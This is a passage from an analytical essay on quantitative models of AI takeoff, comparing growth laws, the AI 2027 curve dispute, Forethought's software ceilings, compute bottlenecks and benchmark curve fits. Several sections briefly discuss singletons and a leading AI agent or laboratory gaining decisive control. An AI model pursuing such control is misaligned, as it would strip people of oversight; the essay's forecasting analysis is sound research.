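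In Langley's model, by contrast, a larger share of resources always speeds up the leader's growth in the same proportion. Adding a feedback delay would weaken the leader's advantage from its share but not remove it. The limit on λ applies to the amplification of small improvements, so more resources would still speed up the ordinary progress that those improvements build on.

### When every test takes time

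Part of the delay is the time it takes to test ideas. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that improve by testing hypotheses one at a time. Each test takes a fixed time, regardless of the result or the agent's intelligence. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others, so one discovery can lead to several more.

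Intelligence, β, is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would lead to an improvement, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) · r

In the simulation, a superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and a regular agent has β = 0.1. When half of all hypotheses are good, guessing works well, so the superintelligent agent succeeds only 1.7 times as often as the regular one. When 1% are good, it succeeds 8.3 times as often. As good hypotheses become rarer still, this ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine.

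Luuk ran five levels of intelligence through six scenarios, 100 times each, and measured how long an agent took to make every improvement it could reach. The superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 time units when each test took 100, compared with 9.4 when each test took 1. The scenarios with slow tests also had more complicated interactions between hypotheses, so test time may not explain the whole difference.

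The ceiling of nine comes partly from Luuk's definition of intelligence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as good at choosing as an agent with β = 0.1. The ceiling is 1,000 against an almost random agent with β = 0.0009, and the largest advantage in the simulation was 82. The minimum time is a more robust result. If reaching the end takes at least n confirmed improvements, no agent in the model can get there in less than n test times.

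The lag between the two agents can be long even when the speed ratio is limited. The reported ratios imply that the regular agent would finish roughly 75 time units after the superintelligent one in the scenario with fast tests and no extra safeguards, and more than 7,000 time units after it with slow tests. Slow tests rule out a sudden takeoff, but they give the agent that finishes first far more time before its rival catches up. Luuk did not simulate agents competing with each other, so the model cannot show whether the leader would use that time to secure its position.

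The fixed test time is the assumption most open to challenge. A more capable system might find faster experiments or ones that test several hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that a new method of testing is itself a hypothesis, which somebody has to test at the old speed. That delays the first drop in test times but doesn't limit how far they can fall afterwards. The simulated agents also cannot run tests in parallel, which is one of the main things a laboratory could do with more computing power. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital work, which includes much of the research that a software-based takeoff would need.

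### The dispute over the AI 2027 growth curve

One published forecast built in an explosion with a single sentence. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 and a model of when AI systems would become superhuman coders, able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. One version of the model extrapolates the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour.

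The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal wrote this as an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the one after that about 3.6. These times form a geometric series that sums to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at month 45. This curve is the power law with q = 1.15, since each doubling takes 2^(1−q), or 0.9, times as long as the last.

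The blow-up date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the level that counts as superhuman. From the forecast's start of 15 minutes, ten doublings bring the horizon to 256 hours after 29 months. From a start of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, the horizon reaches 256 hours after 44.6 months. When a Reddit user ran the forecasters' code with the 15-nanosecond start, the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

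The forecast never used an infinite horizon, because the model stops following the curve at the threshold for superhuman coding. That makes the curve easier to defend as an approximation over a limited range. But the nanosecond example shows that the approaching blow-up still affects the arrival date, because almost any number of doublings fits into the last few months before it.

The forecasters' main argument for the curve was that longer tasks require few extra skills, so going from one week to one year might be easier than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. Even if the argument is right, it supports each doubling being shorter than the last, but not this particular series. If the nth doubling took 4.5/n months, for example, the horizon would reach 256 hours after 13 months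 and would never become infinite.

A second argument was that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite time horizon. The original forecast expressed doubts about this, because METR scores systems on whether they succeed, not whether they beat people. Ord adds that an infinite horizon need not mean infinite capability. The measure resembles the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task. Such a system could still be worse than people at other kinds of thinking.

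METR's data could not settle the dispute. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the data and found that they fitted almost equally well, although one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The curve also left out the feedback from AI systems to AI research, which the model added separately. The program advanced one day at a time, and each day's progress sped up research the next day, so the generation time was effectively one day. The program applied this feedback to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially.

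The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding several mistakes. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible if growth does accelerate. They also thought the case for acceleration was stronger at long horizons, where going from 100 years to 1,000 seemed much easier than from one day to ten. They wrote that without any built-in acceleration, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but still more than 10% likely.

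The group's June 2025 update treated the 10% figure as uncertain, let the acceleration begin at a longer horizon, and raised the probability that such acceleration would occur at some point to about 90%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a larger revision released in December, moved the predicted arrival of superhuman coders from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mostly because it changed how it modelled AI's effect on the speed of AI research. The new model's takeoff levels off at the limits of intelligence, but AI Futures Project still argues that the time-horizon trend should "eventually shoot to infinity". Users who disagree can now select exponential or slower growth.

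## Ceilings that stand for real limits in takeoff forecasts

Some forecasters put a ceiling in a model because they expect AI progress to reach a real limit, not to keep the numbers manageable, so they have to justify its height. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to justify theirs in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulate a company that has just automated all of its AI research, hold its computing power fixed, and estimate how far better software alone could improve its AI.

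### The law of motion

Three equations drive the simulation:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^w · C^(1−w)

L = d · S

S is the level of software, which doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI researchers. R is research input, which combines the AI researchers' labour, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C. L rises in proportion to S, so software improvements feed back into research. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel, and a positive β means that improvements get harder to find. (This β covers only that difficulty, whereas Langley's describes the whole feedback loop.) The constants are a, d and w.

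With C fixed, the three equations reduce to the familiar power law, with a growth exponent of q = 1 + p − β, where p is λ times w. The returns to software research and development, r, are p/β, so each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. At the median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, q is only 1.05 and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. Even so, if the first doubling takes 11 days, S becomes infinite after 11 months.

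Davidson and Houlden prevent this by letting r decline. They subtract a fixed amount from r at every doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, where further progress is impossible. Acceleration ends much earlier, when r falls to 1. If r starts at r₀, this happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the start and the ceiling. A run that starts at 1.2 stops accelerating after a sixth of them.

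### Where the parameters come from

The simulation draws its three main parameters from wide ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

The initial speed-up is the effect of replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times, and the equations above give 15. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

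The estimate of r starts from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments will no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever-larger machines to find new algorithms for. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation.

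That last step assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its ceiling and will improve by three of those orders by 2030, which lowers r by 30%. If the ceiling were six orders away, the same step would leave r at 0.85, and progress would slow down from the start. If it were 16 orders away, r would be 1.38. A mistake about the ceiling therefore also affects the estimate of r.

Davidson and Houlden set the height of the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. The brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 to train, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient. They widen this figure to between two and six. They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. People learn from very little data for the size of their brains, and they spend only part of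 their time on material relevant to AI research. Better teaching material might improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm by 3 to 30. With several other factors, the total comes to between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

Six months earlier, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had put the software ceiling at 9 to 17 orders of magnitude. It started from a system trained with ten times as much computation and did not trim the upper end of the range. It also estimated about 6 further orders of magnitude from better chips, 5 from making more chips with energy captured on Earth, and another 9 from using all the sun's energy. A software ceiling of 13 orders, the midpoint of the range, therefore rises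 to 33 if AI systems can also design chips, build them and put solar power stations in space. A modeller who treats the software figure as a limit on AI in general leaves out 20 of those 33 orders.

### One run with a near and a far ceiling

AI developers have recently increased effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently software uses it, about tenfold a year. Forethought therefore treats one order of magnitude as one year of AI progress at recent rates. Software accounts for half of that progress and has been doubling every three months, or four times a year, so a full year of AI progress corresponds to eight software doublings in the model. The nearest ceiling, at 6 orders of magnitude, is 48 doublings away, and the farthest, at 16, is 128 away.

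At the median speed-up of 8 and a constant pace, software would double 32 times in the first year, which is four years of AI progress. The table shows the results when the pace can change, for the median r and for a higher r of 2.5. The last column keeps r constant until software reaches the ceiling.

| Starting r | Ceiling (orders of magnitude) | Years of progress in first year, r declining | Years of progress in first year, r constant |
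|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 14.9 | 16 |

At the median r, how r declines matters more than how high the ceiling is. If r declines steadily, raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude adds less than two years of progress. If the ceiling is far away, keeping r constant until software reaches it adds almost eleven years. Forethought says the assumption of a steady decline could be wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or stay near their present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit.

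With r at 2.5, the near and far runs barely differ at first. The first five years of progress take 4.0 months under the near ceiling and 3.3 under the far one. After that, the far run keeps accelerating until software doubles every half hour, compared with about once a day at the fastest point of the near run. That speed is hard to reconcile with Ord's argument that each round of the loop has a minimum duration. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which companies use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed, but it sets no minimum training time.

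The ceiling also affects whether the model would produce a singleton, a question Davidson and Houlden did not study. Suppose a second laboratory follows the same path one month behind the first. With r at 1.2, the leader's software level is at most 9 times the follower's under the near ceiling and 16 times under the far one, so a modeller who counts a tenfold lead as a singleton would report one only with the far ceiling. With r at 2.5, the lead reaches a factor of about six million under the near ceiling and more than 10^29 under the far one, so the same modeller would report a singleton with either.

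### What produces the headline probabilities

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random parameter values, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. They found a probability of about 60% that software progress would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten.

These two figures are close to what the initial speed-up would give without feedback. If software progresses f times as fast as before and computing power stands still, overall AI progress is f/2 times as fast. Making three years of progress in one year then requires f to be at least 6, and making ten years of progress requires at least 20. The initial speed-up follows a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, in which each doubling is equally likely, so 60% of draws are above 6 and 17% are above 20. The full simulation, which includes feedback, gives 57% and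 18%. Feedback speeds up progress in some runs and fades in others, and over a year the two effects nearly cancel out in these totals.

The effect of the feedback is clear over shorter periods. At a constant pace, three years of progress would fit into four months in 21% of draws, and ten years would fit in none. In the full simulation, those figures are 41% and 12%. The four-month figures are therefore the place to look for evidence of an explosion in this model.

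The ceiling mainly affects the extreme results. In roughly half of the draws, it is less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress in one year is impossible however high r is. In about a third of the other draws, that much progress does happen in a year. No run can produce more than 16 years of progress in total, so Forethought concludes that progress over a year will not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. Another variant starts before full automation and uses ceilings of 9 to 19 orders of magnitude. This raises the probability of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, although a higher r probably contributed too.

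### The dispute over the limits

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The paper allowed a factor of 3 to 30 for improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, and the reader asked why the factor could not be 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader added that the paper contained no evidence, even informal, about the limits that determine how big the explosion would be, and that most people would see forty pages and a Monte Carlo simulation and overestimate how much was known.

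Davidson replied that the model itself was four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it approached each input from several angles. He listed five kinds of evidence about the size of an explosion:

- r may already be below 1, in which case progress slows early.
- Ten orders of magnitude is a large gain by the standards of past technologies, so r may well fall below 1 on the way.
- There is an estimate of the gap between the first automated researchers and human learning.
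- Readers can check the reasoning behind some of the gains beyond human learning, such as the shortage of data.
- For other gains, people with relevant expertise had guessed the size.

He also accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the range for the ceiling was too narrow and that a wider one would put more probability on dramatic explosions. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added warnings that the results depend heavily on guesswork and that some of the gains could exceed the upper estimates.

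Davidson's list contains evidence about the size of an explosion, so the claim that there is none is false. If r starts below 1, the run slows down whether the ceiling is 16 or 60 orders of magnitude away. The first two items are reasons why progress might stop short of the ceiling, and the other three are reasons to think there is room for improvement, but none of them shows that the room ends at 16 orders of magnitude. The reader was therefore right about the upper limit, and the results that depend on it, such as the 20% probability and the claim about 30-fold progress, are less well supported than the 60% probability of three years of progress in one.

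The reader's complaint about complexity is less convincing, because there are so few equations that anyone can change the ceiling and see how the results change. A vaguer forecast would have contained the same guess about the limits, but the guess would have been harder to find.

### A frontier at 1

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* avoids estimating the distance to the limit by using it as the unit of measurement. Burtsev sets present capability at 0 and the frontier of the current research paradigm at 1, which puts the thresholds for AGI and ASI at 0.5 and 0.8. Research gets harder with the square of the remaining distance. Without any feedback from AI to research, capability reaches level x after

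T = x / (r(1 − x))

years, where r is now the basic speed of research, unrelated to the returns to software. Burtsev sets it at 1/24 per year so that AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, in line with surveys of experts. The recursive gain, a, then measures how strongly better AI speeds up research.

| Scenario | Gain a | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
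| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The 24 years in the first row are an input, and the 96 years follow from Burtsev's thresholds of 0.5 for AGI and 0.8 for ASI. x/(1 − x) is four times as large at 0.8 as at 0.5, so ASI takes four times as long as AGI. With ASI at 0.9 it would take 216 years, and at 0.7 it would take 56. If AGI were at 0.6 and still dated to 2050, research would have to be faster to reach it on time, and ASI at 0.8 would take 64 years instead of 96.

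The result that strong feedback cuts the gap between AGI and ASI from 72 years to less than six months depends partly on where the thresholds are set. In the rapid scenario, improvements amplify one another until capability reaches about 0.87, so capability passes both thresholds in the same burst of progress. An ASI threshold of 0.9 would lie beyond that burst. In the transient takeoff, amplification ends at about 0.67, above the AGI threshold but below the ASI threshold.

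If the basic speed of research stays fixed, moving the thresholds doesn't change the path of capability, where amplification begins and ends, or the order of the scenarios. Burtsev calls the threshold placements illustrative, and no direct measurements constrain the gain or the shape of the frontier either.

A ratio test is unsuitable for this scale. Every laboratory's score approaches 1, so none can score ten times as high as a rival that has passed 0.1. The scale is also logarithmic in the cost of research tasks, and nobody knows how large a cost reduction the distance from 0 to 1 represents. A laboratory at 0.8 could therefore be slightly cheaper to run than one at 0.5, or a million times cheaper.

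Burtsev also considers a ceiling that rises over time. Suppose ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If twice the computing power needed for AGI is available when the software reaches AGI, the supply takes another 15.6 years to reach the ASI requirement. With eight times as much, it takes 10.1 years. In the weak self-amplification scenario, the software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI, so only the smaller supply delays ASI. In the rapid scenario, the software takes less than six months, but either supply would stretch the gap to a decade or more. A company might then have the software for ASI for years without the machines to run it, and the agent with the most chips, rather than the best algorithms, could gain control.

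### A ceiling on speed

A shortage of computing power could also limit how fast software improves. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and at some point adding more AI researchers without more chips may achieve little. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this objection with a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

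pace = [½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is the labour of researchers, both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ determines how well one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve. As L grows without limit while C stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace of software progress approaches 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. With ρ = −0.2 this is 2^5, or 32, so even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today.

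| AI labour, relative to today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the pace to between 2 and 100 times today's. The research group Epoch AI used an estimate of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon stall.

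Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would also become cleverer and faster. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments is not really fixed. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible, since abundant labour could design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of progress in under a year despite compute bottlenecks.

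The figure of 32 also depends on giving each input a weight of ½. If computing power has a weight of 0.3, the limit at ρ = −0.2 is about 410, and with a weight of 0.7 it is about 6. Forethought treats the weights as less important than ρ, but within the range that Davidson favours they can matter as much. A commenter on the post imagined a company with today's computing power and a single slow researcher. An economist there could use the same formula to conclude that unlimited labour would make progress only a few times faster, although real companies already work far faster than that. Equal weights can be right for only one starting point. They also make the formula symmetrical, which implies that today's researchers could not go more than 32 times faster with unlimited computing power.

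A compute bottleneck can prevent a singleton by limiting the speed of progress, even in a model with no ceiling on capability. Once extra AI labour stops helping, research input is constant, but improvements still get harder to find. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, the growth exponent q then falls from 1.05 to 0.75. Software still improves without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, and the ratio between two laboratories a fixed time apart shrinks towards 1.

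Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets ρ to 0 and has no limit on speed. Four months before the paper came out, Davidson had said that a ρ of 0 was probably a bit too high. In the far run with r at 2.5, the pace reaches more than 4,000 times today's, which even a ρ of −0.1 would rule out.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). Above 1, either input can largely replace the other, and below 1 they are complements. Davidson's ρ of −0.2 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83.

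The estimated elasticity of substitution depended on how they measured the computing input. Using raw computing power, they estimated 2.58, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes. Using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, they estimated −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more computing power per employee, but each near-frontier experiment had become more expensive because the models had grown.

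The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. They point out that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Davidson argues that this number fell over the past decade without slowing progress, which would be evidence against the second version.

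The condition for an explosion depends on whether a model assumes that labour can replace computing power. If it can, the feedback from AI researchers counts towards the growth exponent. Whitfill and Wu show that otherwise an explosion would require software to improve explosively even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

### What an explosion condition leaves out

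Other researchers ask whether progress would accelerate at all, rather than how high the ceiling is. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress accelerates at a given moment only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it released its coding agent. That works out at 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

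But the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe each point's effect has been growing. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold.

Passing the threshold may also produce only a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration. AI systems will improve some parts of the process sooner than others, and some of those parts have low ceilings. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If two steps of training cost the same, and AI makes one almost free but cannot improve the other, total costs fall by about half and then stop falling. Models with a single ceiling for all software omit these local ceilings, which could end an acceleration long before software as a whole is near its limit.

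Tadepalli finds that an explosion occurs in 49% of draws, but his condition for an explosion describes what happens as technology improves without limit, so the result applies to a world with no ceiling. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and so omits the bottleneck that Davidson examines, as do Whitfill and Wu. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

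Whether an explosion occurs depends heavily on one input, the rate at which AI systems get cheaper to run at a given level of performance. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the lowest rates, while 85% of draws in the highest fifth produce one. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether there is an explosion, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

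A ceiling could make many of these explosions very short. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to efficiency is 1.07, barely above 1. If those returns declined in the way Davidson and Houlden assume, they would fall to 1 after about 7% of the doublings to the ceiling. This would take three to eight doublings of software for ceilings of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or at most about one year of AI progress at recent rates.

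## Fitting growth laws to measurements that have ceilings

Davidson and Houlden's ceiling is an estimate of how good AI software can become. The tests that track AI progress also have ceilings, because no system can score above 100%, and a modeller who fits a growth law to test scores can mistake the limit of the test for a limit of AI. Arguments about self-improvement support the idea that capability feeds back on its own growth, but the growth exponent q has to be estimated from data. A small error in that estimate matters because growth always blows up at a q of 1.05 but never at 0.95.

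### What a fit has to find

Under the power law, the percentage growth rate is k · S^(q−1). If that rate changes by a factor F while S rises by a factor H, then

q − 1 = ln F / ln H

For example, if S rises a hundredfold and its growth rate doubles, q is 1.15. If the growth rate stays the same, q is 1, and if it halves, q is 0.85.

The formula works only if k stays constant, but k covers everything else that affects the pace, such as the number of researchers and the money spent on chips. These inputs have been growing for years, so AI progress could speed up without any feedback. Tadepalli therefore divides the growth rate of AI capability or efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

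The value of q also depends on the scale used to measure S. If one modeller uses S and another uses S², the same history can give a q of 1.3 for the first and 1.15 for the second. Both values are above 1, but on a logarithmic scale such as Elo, exponential growth has a q of 0 instead of 1. Tadepalli notes that the level of technology in his model has no natural units, so data can determine only certain ratios between the model's exponents, not each exponent separately.

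### Langley's fits

Langley's theorem assumes that growth becomes faster than exponential above some threshold, and *The Singleton Attractor* looks for signs of this in data as of 13 May 2026. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Langley fits a curve on that scale and estimates its curvature. Positive curvature means growth is faster than exponential, and negative curvature means it is slower.

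For the computing power used to train frontier models from 2012 to 2026, the curvature is +0.005, with an interval that includes zero, which is consistent with ordinary exponential growth. If the curvature is the coefficient on time squared, with computing power in orders of magnitude and time in years, and if computing power grows about fivefold a year, then q is about 1.01. Under the same assumptions, the q of 1.3 in Langley's main runs would need a curvature of about 0.17.

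Training compute is a poor stand-in for S, though. Its growth depends on companies' budgets and chip supply, and the systems they train could be improving faster or slower than compute grows. The threshold may also lie above the level of any system in the data. If so, no fit to past growth could test it.

Langley also fits five benchmarks. Because a score cannot exceed 100%, the paper transforms it to −log10(1 − score), so 90% becomes 1 and 99% becomes 2. Each extra unit is a tenfold fall in the error rate, and the transformed score has no upper limit. Langley reports a significant slowdown on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. But the interval for the curvature extends to +0.001. Because it includes zero, the slowdown is not significant at that interval's confidence level.

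### When flawed questions look like a slowdown

The transformation removes the ceiling only if a perfect model would score 100%. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions on a test, so a perfect model scores 95%. The transformed score then cannot exceed −log10(0.05), or 1.30. In the table below, a model's error rate on the sound questions falls by the same factor every year, so its true transformed score rises in a straight line.

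| Year | True transformed score | Reported score | Transformed reported score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 65.0% | 0.46 | |
| 2 | 1.0 | 85.5% | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 92.0% | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 94.1% | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 94.7% | 1.28 | 0.05 |

A fit to the fourth column would show a strong slowdown in a model that is not slowing down. A fit can also show a slowdown when the model is speeding up. If the true score doubled every year, from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4, the reported gains would be 0.38, 0.39 and 0.07, so the reported gain would be smallest in the last year, when the true gain was largest.

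Replacing 100% with the test's real ceiling would fix this, but the modeller would need to know that ceiling precisely. If the real ceiling were 96% and the modeller assumed 95%, the corrected score would go to infinity as the model approached 95%, and an ordinary improvement would look like a blow-up.

The transformation also makes scores near the top very noisy. On a 50-question test with no flawed questions, going from 48 correct answers to 49 adds 0.30 to the transformed score, as much as going from 0 to 25. Answering all 50 correctly makes the score infinite.

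The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The transformed score rose from 0.02 to 1.62. Later models may be far better at mathematics, but they can gain at most 2.4 percentage points on this test, so progress will appear to stop if the series is extended.

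### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped fits

METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, because tasks can always be longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits an exponential to the horizons of 12 frontier models. The exponential explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a straight line and a hyperbola both fit poorly.

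If METR used the simplest hyperbola, a/(T − t), the poor fit is evidence against a q of 2 but little evidence for or against a q of 1.05 or 1.15. METR also considered a double exponential, which includes the ordinary exponential as a special case and so can always fit at least as well. METR decided against it because, with only 12 models, the extra parameters were more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast.

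*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the same kind of data support an S-shaped curve equally well. METR had reported that an S-curve would not start to bend until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to data from 15 models and put its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025, a date already past. Langley credits them with comparing exponential and hyperbolic curves, but METR made that comparison, and Ge and colleagues fitted no hyperbola.

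To explain the bend, they model the time horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning methods that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, each following its own S-curve. When one levels off, growth in the other can keep the product looking exponential for years. They estimate that base models reached their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. In their model, growth then levels off unless another breakthrough starts a new S-curve.

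The fits differ greatly in their mean squared error:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base model and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base model and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base model and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Ge and colleagues chose the single S-curve to minimise this same squared error, while METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting 176 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160 is a 10% miss and adds 256 to the squared error, whereas predicting ten minutes for a model with a horizon of one minute is a tenfold miss but adds only 81. The single S-curve therefore does best on a measure that depends almost entirely on the last few models.

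The bottom row confirms the problem. That model becomes a single exponential like METR's when its reasoning part is close to zero, so it should never fit worse. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative and do not claim to refute METR. METR's worry about extra parameters applies to Ge and colleagues' model too, but that makes the exponential the simpler choice without showing that it is right.

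### Why early data fit every curve

Suppose three curves start at S = 1 with the same growth rate: a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, an exponential curve, and the AI 2027 curve, which follows the power law with q = 1.15. One unit of time is one doubling of the exponential.

| Doublings of the exponential | Logistic | Exponential | q = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8 | 12 |
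| 5 | 25 | 32 | 133 |
| 7 | 58 | 128 | 5,850 |

After the exponential has doubled three times, the highest curve is only about 1.6 times the lowest, though one will level off at 100 and another will reach infinity before the exponential has doubled ten times. The curves are even closer in a real fit, because the modeller can adjust each one's starting level and growth rate to match the data.

A high R² does little to distinguish exponential growth from other growth laws. If a system goes through ten doublings with q = 1.15 and is measured at regular intervals without error, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the measurements has an R² of about 0.98, the value Ge and colleagues quote for METR's exponential. For a logistic curve that has gone through ten doublings and reached half its ceiling, the R² is above 0.99. METR's data could therefore look almost as they do if growth were heading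 for a blow-up or had just passed its inflection point.

The curves differ in how the points deviate from a straight line. Under q = 1.15, the first and last points lie above the line and the middle ones below it, while under the logistic curve the reverse is true. But a dozen models with uncertain horizons are too few to establish either pattern, and the last two or three largely determine which curve fits better.

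### Accelerations in 2024 and 2025

The post *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the doubling time of the time horizon fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models. If the horizon had risen a hundredfold between the two periods, the formula would give a q of 1.15, but a one-time improvement in training methods that doubled the growth rate would produce the same two doubling times.

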